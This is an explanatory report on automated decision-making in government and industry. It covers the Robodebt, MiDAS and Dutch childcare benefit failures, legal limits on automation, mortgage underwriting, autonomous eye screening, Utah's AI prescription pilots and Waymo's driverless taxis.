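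Consistency is valuable when a rule gives the right result, but when the result is wrong, nobody gets an exception. Suppose a rule is unjust in 100 of the 10,000 cases it covers, and half of all officers would notice and make an exception. If officers decide, about 50 of those people get a fair result. If a model always applies the rule, none do, unless it flags the case for someone else. But officers may also make mistaken exceptions in some of the other 9,900 cases, so the model could still be right more often overall.

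Posner would keep people for decisions that could go either way, even though people have no special skill at making them. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he wants a person to decide such cases so that others can dispute the result. They can criticise a judge for a close decision, demand reasons, and sometimes appeal or vote for someone else.

### Why people prefer human deciders

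Many members of the public share Posner's preference. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States. Each person considered one of four decisions and rated how acceptable it would be for an employee or an automated system to assess the risk involved, such as the risk that a borrower would default. The table shows how many found each one at least somewhat acceptable.

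| Decision | Human decider | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Length of a prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

People significantly preferred a human decider in every case except insurance. Most did not find even a human acceptable for deciding prison sentences, perhaps because the scenario described a company employee rather than a judge.

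Many of the participants' reasons correspond to the parts of moral judgement. They thought people could look beyond the numbers, for example by seeing that a young adult or an immigrant may have a short credit history without being a bad risk. They valued compassion and the power to override a result the data seemed to require. The study's title comes from a participant who was thinking about prisoners with a high predicted risk of reoffending. Participants also worried that it would be hard to find out why a system had made a decision, appeal against it, or know who was accountable.

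They also saw drawbacks in human deciders, including employees' prejudices, bad moods and pressure to meet quotas, and some liked the idea that a machine has no feelings about the applicant. They listed emotion as both an advantage and a disadvantage of human deciders. In the prison scenario, some hoped it would help the decider understand a prisoner, while others feared that sympathy or anger would distort the sentence.

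The survey measures opinions about hypothetical cases, so it can't show that human deciders have the qualities people hope for. It also didn't test how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide. When Bosri and colleagues asked participants to choose between versions of an automated system, 80% of those considering prison sentences preferred a more accurate system that favoured one group to a fairer system that made more mistakes. People who care that much about accuracy might accept a machine if it were clearly more accurate than the employee.

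## What happened when governments automated decisions about welfare and tax?

Governments automated whole classes of decisions decades before software could learn from data. The early programs applied fixed rules, mostly to match records and do arithmetic. Some worked well for years, while others sent demands for money to hundreds of thousands of people who owed nothing. The failures had more to do with what officials programmed the software to calculate, and how they treated people who didn't reply, than with how advanced the software was.

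### From caseworkers to system designers

Over about thirty years, officials at the Dutch student grants office went from having wide discretion to having almost none. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how they once estimated parents' incomes, telephoned students to ask how they were getting on, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study.

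The office brought in its first computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print letters. Automating one step led the office to standardise the steps before it. A computer can print standard decisions only if someone has sorted the decisions into types, and once the types are fixed, the office knows which facts it needs and can ask for them on a form. By the early 1980s, officers mostly pressed a button to accept the decision the computer proposed, so the computer had in effect replaced them. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms took the officers' place. In the 1990s, students began to send their details electronically, so the number of clerks began to fall. An official considered a student's circumstances only if the student formally objected.

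Traffic fines changed much faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let them off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge had the last word. A new law then moved these offences out of criminal law and set a fixed fine for each amount of excess speed, whatever the circumstances. Cameras photographed number plates, and a central agency sent fines without anybody assessing the case. A driver who could prove that a road sign was missing might once have paid less, but the new law didn't allow reductions for this. The computers didn't have to match the judgement of the police and prosecutors because lawmakers had removed the need for it.

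Bovens and Zouridis call the result a "system-level bureaucracy". Discretion moves from caseworkers to the people who design the software. If a statute contains a vague term, a designer has to choose one meaning, which the program then applies to everyone. The designers of the student grants system built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that a court later rejected. A designer's mistake can affect every applicant, not just the ones a single caseworker handles.

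The change also had benefits. When a program made the decision, officials could no longer be influenced by seeing who had come by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on similar offices, where decisions followed the law much better when software supported the whole decision. Most errors happened where it supported only part of the decision and staff relied on it too heavily for the rest.

They expected this kind of automation to spread where the law has an if/then form, cases are numerous and one central agency handles them. They also recommended hardship clauses, public access to the decision rules, and parliamentary checks on the software. Thirteen years later, Australia automated a process with many cases and one central agency, but the program applied a different rule from the one in the law.

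### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia pays income support by the fortnight and reduces it when the recipient earns more than a certain amount in that fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to the benefits agency, and employers report annual totals to the tax office. When the figures didn't match, officers at the Department of Human Services used to review the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details of each payment.

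In 2015 the government adopted a plan to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past years, about 14 times as many as officers would have reviewed for those years at the old rate. It expected the plan and some related measures to save $1.7 billion. People later called the scheme Robodebt. The Royal Commission that investigated it explains the process in its overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023):

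1. The department obtained the earnings that each person's employer had reported to the tax office.
2. A program compared them with what the person had declared.
3. If the figures differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain why.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the program spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be the whole year.
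5. Wherever the average was high enough to reduce that fortnight's benefit, the program recorded an overpayment.
6. The department demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take the person's tax refund or send in debt collectors.

Suppose a woman earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefit. For simplicity, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 in a fortnight.

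- Average earnings: $13,000 / 26 = $500 a fortnight
- Reduction in benefit: ($500 − $150) × 0.50 = $175 a fortnight
- Debt: 13 × $175 = $2,275

She owes nothing, but the department would bill her $2,502.50, including the penalty. Employers did not have to report the exact dates of a job. If hers had, the program would have assigned $1,000 to each fortnight she worked and nothing to the others, and found no debt. Someone who actually earned $500 every fortnight and concealed it while on benefit would have received the same bill, because the averages are identical.

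The program in this example is excellent at division but poor at finding out whether somebody owes money. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly earnings so that people would get help when they had little or no income. Peter Whiteford, a professor who studied the data for the Royal Commission, had warned in 2017 about averaging. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking that "they can't possibly have done that".

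Officers had sometimes used averaging before, often when the recipient agreed that it gave the right figure, but under Robodebt nobody had to check the figure. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters and told officers to send callers back to the website. Recipients had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some letters went to old addresses. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that it would raise most debts without hearing from the recipient.

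In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and no corrupt conduct by the other four. One of the two had misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. The anti-corruption commission did not refer them for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

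The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that Robodebt was operating lawfully. The scheme continued until November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of it were unlawful. By then, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, perhaps because it counts people differently. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected, so much of the expected saving disappeared. Until then, the people who received false bills had borne most of the cost of the mistakes.

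### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar error but accused claimants of fraud. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared claimants' records with employers' reports and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. Sometimes the program created the discrepancy by spreading a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter. It sent flagged claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If a claimant didn't answer within ten days, the program could record a finding of fraud. The state could demand the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $2,000 could become a bill for $10,000 before interest.

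Fraud is harder to establish than a debt because it depends on what the person knew and intended, and a missed questionnaire is almost no evidence of either.

The agency reviewed a first batch of 22,427 automated fraud findings and reversed 93% of them. Its full review in 2017 covered about 62,800 findings made up to August 2015. The computer had made about 40,200 of these alone, and the agency found that 85% of them were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,600 or so, and the agency found that 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false.

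The error rate was about half as high when people were involved, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Wrongly accusing people of fraud 44% of the time is still very bad. The staff probably started with the program's flag and the same faulty records, and so repeated many of its mistakes.

In 2015 Michigan stopped making fraud findings without human review, and in 2017 its legislature reduced the penalties. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that claimants could sue for damages over violations of their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

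### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents received ruinous repayment demands even though officials stayed involved. Dutch parents get childcare benefit in advance, based on estimates of their income and costs, and the tax administration settles the amount after the year ends. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error, and officials reviewed the riskiest ones by hand. Lack of Dutch nationality could raise the score, and Amnesty International found that the officials were not told why the model had rated a family as high risk.

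The model helped to choose which families were suspected, but a harsh reading of the law determined how much they had to repay. Parents have to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. For years, the tax administration held that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share in a given year were entitled to no benefit at all for that year.

Suppose childcare costs €11,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and a mother can prove she paid €800 of the remaining €1,000. She must repay about €180 if the benefit is reduced in proportion to the unpaid cost, but the full €10,000 under the all-or-nothing reading.

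A person with moral judgement would see that this is far out of proportion to the missing €200. Some people did object, including a lawyer inside the tax administration, who advised in 2017 that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow the advice. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Both managers and judges would have opposed an official who wanted to apply equity, which means correcting a rule where it gives an unjust result.

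A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The three systems differ a good deal in how much they left to software:

| System | Capability | Autonomy | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Good at arithmetic, poor at establishing whether someone owed money | High when the recipient did not reply or only confirmed the annual total | None in the program. Lawyers raised the problem, but the scheme went ahead |
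| MiDAS | Very poor at identifying fraud | High for about 40,200 findings, lower for the rest | None in the program, although fraud depends on intent |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Unclear, because the score predicted risk and did not decide what parents owed | Limited, because officials reviewed the cases it selected | Officials were capable of it, but the accepted reading of the law left them little room |

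Giving the software less autonomy would probably have helped in Australia, where officers had previously asked employers for the missing details. Less autonomy helped only partly in Michigan and was not enough in the Netherlands. More capable software probably would not have solved the problem. A modern language model could have read payslips and might well have detected that averaging conflicted with the statute, but the Australian government's own lawyers had identified that conflict before the scheme began.

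### Why automated tax assessment works better

Denmark also handles income tax largely without people and treats silence as agreement. Employers, banks and pension funds report what they have paid each person. The tax authority calculates the tax and puts the result online, and taxpayers who find it correct don't have to do anything.

Denmark's automated tax calculation works where Robodebt did not mainly because it uses data for the right period. Income tax depends mostly on income over the year, which is what employers report. Robodebt used the same kind of annual figure to estimate income in individual fortnights. Danish taxpayers also see the calculation soon after the year ends, when they can still easily find a payslip and correct any error before it causes much trouble.

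The Danish approach works less well for income that nobody else reports. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), the economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the tax authority on an experiment covering more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited about half of them, chosen at random. People had failed to declare well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but around 40% of the income that nobody else reported. The study was about evasion, so it is weaker evidence on how often the system charges people too much. It does suggest that automated assessment is reliable mostly because employers and banks report what they pay people, and that a better program could not make up for the lack of such reports when, for example, a plumber takes cash.

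Germany has written some of the conditions for success into law. Since 2017 its tax offices have been able to assess a return entirely by computer if nothing in it needs an official's attention. The law requires them to select some returns at random for a full human check and to let officials examine any other return they choose. The tax form also has a field for anything the taxpayer thinks the program would miss, and filling it in sends that part of the return to an official. Robodebt's designers, by contrast, had tried to prevent telephone calls.

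### How the law decides what a computer may decide

Germany's general law on administrative procedure limits automation by type of decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision. Since 2017, section 35a of the German law has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has a margin of assessment when the law uses an open term, such as a "suitable" candidate, and courts leave much of the evaluation to the authority. A computer could therefore charge a fixed fee for a permit if a law allowed it, but could not decide by itself whether to make an exception.

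This bar is narrower than it may sound, because German tax and social security have their own procedural codes. The social security code allows full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually, and does not mention discretion. But the authority must consider relevant facts that the person has provided and the automatic process would miss.

A ban on automating discretionary decisions would not alone have stopped any of the three failures. Whether someone owes a benefit debt is a matter of fact and law, so Robodebt could have passed that part of the German test, though it would have failed for other reasons. Whether a claimant in Michigan committed fraud is also a matter of fact and law, and the agency had to establish what the claimant intended. In the Dutch case, officials made the decisions. Lawmakers can also remove discretion in order to automate,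 as the Dutch did with speeding, but at least they then have to debate the loss of flexibility in public before a designer builds it into a program.

Australian courts have also asked whether an automated output is a decision at all. In *Pintarich*, the 2018 case about a letter that seemed to waive the interest a taxpayer owed, two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision because it did not result from a mental process. A tax officer had entered some details into a template for bulk letters and had not read the result before it went out. The third judge, Justice Kerr, disagreed because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to technology, since agencies increasingly act without anyone thinking about the particular case.

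Kerr's view seems fairer to the people who receive such letters. If an automated letter is not a decision, an agency can disown a letter that favours the taxpayer. Someone who receives an unfavourable letter may also find it harder to go to court, because some appeals can be made only against a "decision". The majority's rule does, however, protect the public from being bound by a clerical error.

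Parliament can avoid the difficulty by legislating that a computer's output counts as somebody's decision. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, advises that a system needs express legal authority before it makes decisions under a statute, and that the law should name the office-holder who counts as having made each decision. That settles who is answerable, but it doesn't mean anyone has thought about the individual case. The note separately warns about systems that apply fixed criteria where the law requires someone to consider the merits.

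### Australian reform in 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The commission said people should have a clear way to seek a review, and websites should explain in plain language how each system works. It also said agencies should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and a public body should audit the systems for fairness and technical quality. The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, but more than three years later it has not passed a law to implement them.

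The Australian government held a consultation on regulating automated decision-making (ADM) that ended in January 2025. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government again announced plans for a framework, with the Attorney-General in charge. From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require privacy policies to state what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make using personal information.

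Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, explain decisions to the people affected, and make sure staff could override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems and have the Ombudsman audit the systems. Such a bill is unlikely to pass without government support.

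The government has repeated part of the older pattern in aged care. Since November 2025, an algorithm, the Integrated Assessment Tool, has determined how much home support an older person receives. A trained assessor carries out the assessment but cannot change the result. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove assessors' power to override it dated from preparations for the 2024–25 budget. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold.

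We can't tell how often the tool is wrong from an increase in requests, since a new programme may produce more complaints for other reasons. But an assessor who has met the applicant knows things that the tool's questions may not cover. If nobody can act on that knowledge, the department loses a chance to correct individual mistakes and an early warning that the tool is going wrong. Letting assessors override the tool might still not improve the average decision, as the research on bail judges suggests.

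The Senate passed a bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor Party voted against it. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the minister then promised a different form of human intervention. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney complains that the government's solution covers only "clearly incorrect" results. An assessor who thinks a result is somewhat too low would still have to rely on the older person to request a review.

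### AI in American rulemaking

Officials in the United States have begun to use AI to help write or repeal the rules that agencies apply. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that President Trump had set up, had built a tool to find regulations that the law did not require. Its creators hoped to eliminate about half of some 200,000 federal regulations. The housing department had used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks, and an employee there told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model.

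Staff are supposed to review the output in both cases, so officially this is task replacement. Whether it stays that way will depend on how much time they have. The Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" was describing a shortage of staff. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

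American agencies often have to explain their rules more fully than their decisions about individual benefits. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, respond to significant public comments, and give reasons for the rule. A court can review those reasons and strike down the rule if they are arbitrary, whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft. These steps offer a chance to catch a misread statute before it affects anyone, which the people who received Robodebt letters never had. But the steps work only if someone at the agency reads the comments carefully, and agencies can also use AI to summarise the comments.

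## What did automated systems need to take over decisions in lending, medicine and driving?

In all three fields, a system took over a limited decision while people kept the cases it couldn't handle. Developers could also show that the system did the job about as well as people, or better, though this evidence is much stronger for mortgages and driving than for prescriptions. Mistakes also tend to be noticed without an appeal, because a borrower stops paying or a car crashes, whereas people who received Robodebt letters had to prove the mistake themselves.

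### Mortgage lending

In underwriting, a lender checks an applicant's finances and decides whether the loan is an acceptable risk. Until the 1990s, American underwriters read each file and applied written guidelines, with considerable room for exceptions. In 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two companies that buy a large share of the country's mortgages from lenders, introduced software that predicts default from facts such as the applicant's credit record and deposit. A lender enters an application and learns within minutes whether the company would buy the loan. If the software doesn't approve the loan, a human underwriter can still assess it.

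*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002), by Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn, is the best-known comparison of software with human underwriters. It compared the software's ratings of about 1,000 loans with those of underwriters who had reassessed the files by hand. Freddie Mac had bought the loans in 1993 and 1994 under a programme for lower-income borrowers. Every borrower had received a loan, so the researchers could count the defaults among those each method would have refused, whereas the bail researchers had to estimate the equivalent figure.

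| | Share of loans rated acceptable | Default rate of acceptable loans, compared with average | Default rate of the other loans, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 52% | 1.04 times | 0.96 times |
| Software | 87% | 0.70 times | 3.0 times |

Suppose 10 out of 100 of these borrowers defaulted. The underwriters would have refused 48 people, about 43 of whom repaid. Their ratings barely predicted who would repay. The software would have refused 13 people, about nine of whom repaid. It would have accepted 35 more people than the underwriters, with less than one extra default.

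The comparison probably overstates the software's advantage somewhat. A lender had already approved all of these loans, so the sample, like Dawes's, leaves out the hopeless applications. Gates and Zorn also worked for Freddie Mac, which owned the software. Still, the difference is large, and it fits the older research on experts and formulas. Inside Mortgage Finance, a trade publication, reported the conclusion that the software was more predictive and less discriminatory than traditional processing.

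Lenders adopted the software quickly. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, already described such systems as a tool of choice. The savings came mostly from low-risk borrowers. Passmore and Sparks (1997), in *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, had predicted that automation would make these borrowers cheaper to identify and process but would not reduce costs much for high-risk ones. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) reported that people typically still underwrote the riskier subprime loans by hand.

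Credit Slips also criticised the software as unfair to people with unusual finances. The software ignored rent and utility payments and could not assess applicants with little or no credit history, which shut out many minority and lower-income borrowers. Fannie Mae's software has been able to consider on-time rent payments since 2021, but someone who has always paid in cash may still have few records for it to assess.

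Automated mortgage underwriting does not use race as an input, and this seems to help. The Philadelphia Fed (2022) found that it appears to reduce discrimination without eliminating it. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, the economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo found that the software was less likely to approve minority applicants. Differences in measured risk explained all but one or two percentage points of the gap in refusals, and some of the remainder probably reflected risks missing from their data.

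That evidence mainly concerns whether lenders treat applicants with similar finances alike. It doesn't settle whether a system should count a lack of savings against people whose families had less chance to build wealth. Software can apply either rule, but people have to choose which. Here, Congress banned lending decisions based on race, and Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae chose which other facts to use and how much risk to accept.

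*Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) reports that almost all lenders now use automated underwriting for some part of the work. Their staff still check documents, and the lender can refuse a loan that the software approved. By contract, the company that bought the loan and any mortgage insurer generally bear the loss if the borrower defaults, but the company can make the lender buy the loan back if the application contained false information. A refused applicant can get specific reasons from the lender, which can't simply blame the software.

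This gives lenders a reason to check what they enter, but only if they expect to be caught. Credit Slips warned in 2006 that fraud and sloppy underwriting were making the software's recommendations worthless. After the housing crash, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae demanded that lenders buy back tens of billions of dollars of loans, but by then many of the borrowers had lost their homes.

### An eye test without a specialist

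Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness, but doctors can usually prevent this if they find the damage early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), a system that tests for the disease without a specialist. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, it was the first autonomous AI system approved by the FDA whose images and results no clinician has to interpret.

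A staff member at an ordinary doctor's clinic photographs the patient's eyes. Within minutes, the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should return in a year. If the software can't get a usable picture, the patient also goes to a specialist.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the software on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff took the pictures for the software. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The software detected 87.2% of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity).

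Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people and 100 have the disease. The software finds 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 healthy people to a specialist, so nearly half of its referrals are false alarms. Whether 13 missed cases is acceptable depends on how many cases would be found without the software. If 40 of the 100 would never have seen a specialist, even a perfect specialist would find only 60. The trial did not test this comparison, or whether the people the software referred went to their appointments.

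The trial also found that the software could produce a result 96.1% of the time. Michael Abràmoff, who invented the system, told Medicine Iowa that this rate matters more when no person oversees the diagnosis. A system that rejected every difficult picture could be very accurate on the rest while leaving most of the work to specialists. Abràmoff also founded the company, but the reading centre was independent, and the company had agreed with the FDA beforehand on the minimum results required. Setting those minimums required a payoff judgement about how many missed cases and false alarms a clinic should tolerate.

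The FDA permitted the system only for patients aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded pregnant women and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, and it required clinics to use a particular camera. A negative result does not rule out glaucoma, which a specialist might have noticed during the same visit.

The maker carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for wrong results when a clinic uses the system as directed. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should do both, because they are best placed to manage the risk. The clinic remains responsible for testing the right patients and following up the results. For example, a doctor who tests someone with sudden vision loss and relies on a negative result could not reasonably blame the software.

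### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has let a company called Doctronic test an AI system that decides whether to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process:

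1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. If the network shows a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
3. The system asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
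4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor to review a renewal. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances such as opioids. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 permitted drugs. Many are ordinary, such as vitamins and antihistamines, but the list also includes blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Renewing these can be dangerous if the patient's health has changed.

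The agreement increases the system's autonomy in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The same software could go from assisting a doctor to replacing one in most cases within a year.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results Utah published from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, who thought the referral overcautious in 31% of them. For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals, about 65 of which the doctor wasn't ready to approve, and 280 referrals, about 87 of which the doctor thought overcautious.

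A second doctor then reviewed the renewals the first had not approved. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. That figure is too high, because reviewing just the disagreements could only raise the agreement rate. A second doctor might have objected to some of the renewals the first approved.

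The reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on the information its system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and no other record showed it, the doctor and the system would both miss it. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a renewal was safe. The state has begun an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The pilot was still in its first phase in August, so doctors were approving every renewal.

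The Utah Department of Commerce has set a numerical standard for another company, Legion. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the decisions Legion's system makes in the first phase and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's 91%, or even 97%, would fall short, though the two pilots may not measure agreement in the same way. Doctronic's pilot agreement lists the rate at which doctors agree with its system as a benchmark but doesn't give a number.

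In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

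That answer is reasonable for the first phase but doesn't address the later ones, which are the purpose of the pilot. The board and Doctronic disagree more fundamentally about what to compare the system with. The board described how a careful doctor handles a refill, while Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) raises the same issue when it considers whether the system should need access to patients' health records, since many clinicians also decide without complete information. A study comparing patient outcomes after ordinary and automated renewals would help more than another agreement rate.

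Responsibility is also less clear than it was for the eye test. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring the system, protects the state from claims and leaves injured patients free to sue. It also lets a doctor be the named prescriber on a renewal without dealing with the patient, and regulators have agreed not to discipline the doctor for that. The named prescriber may therefore have made no decision about the renewal. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

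Utah nevertheless went further in September, when a company called Nolla Health launched a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from approved treatments and can't handle severe acne. A doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, then reviews those for the next 500 daily after they go out. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told the publication that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal programme.

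### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxi services still employ many people. In February 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025.

Waymo has the best published safety record. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Driverless companies have to report their crashes to federal regulators, but people don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers had to adjust the human figures for the missing ones. Serious crashes are also rare, which leaves a wide margin of error around the 85%.

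A study with the insurer Swiss Re avoided some of these problems by counting insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo took part in both studies, but a favourable choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain differences this large.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have had one or two deaths over the 127 million driverless miles that Waymo had logged by September 2025. A fleet needs to drive several hundred million miles before a low number of deaths is good evidence of safety.

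When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, such as which lane is open beside roadworks. The worker looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path, but does not steer or brake. The car decides whether it can safely follow the suggestion. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

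Other staff rescue stranded cars, speak to passengers and the police, and clean and charge the fleet. Waymo has paid delivery drivers to close doors that passengers left open, because the car can't leave until they are shut. Software now does nearly all of the driving, but other people do much of what a taxi driver does between rides.

One remote worker can serve 43 cars only if the cars rarely need help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at dead traffic lights that staff fell behind, and some cars blocked the road. Remote workers can also be wrong. According to a preliminary National Transportation Safety Board report, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past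 the bus.

Engineers make most of the moral choices before a car leaves the depot, when they decide how much room it should give a cyclist or how far it should slow down near a school. A rule that is sensible in general can still cause serious harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car pulled over as it would after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet. Almost any human driver who knew she was there would have stayed still.

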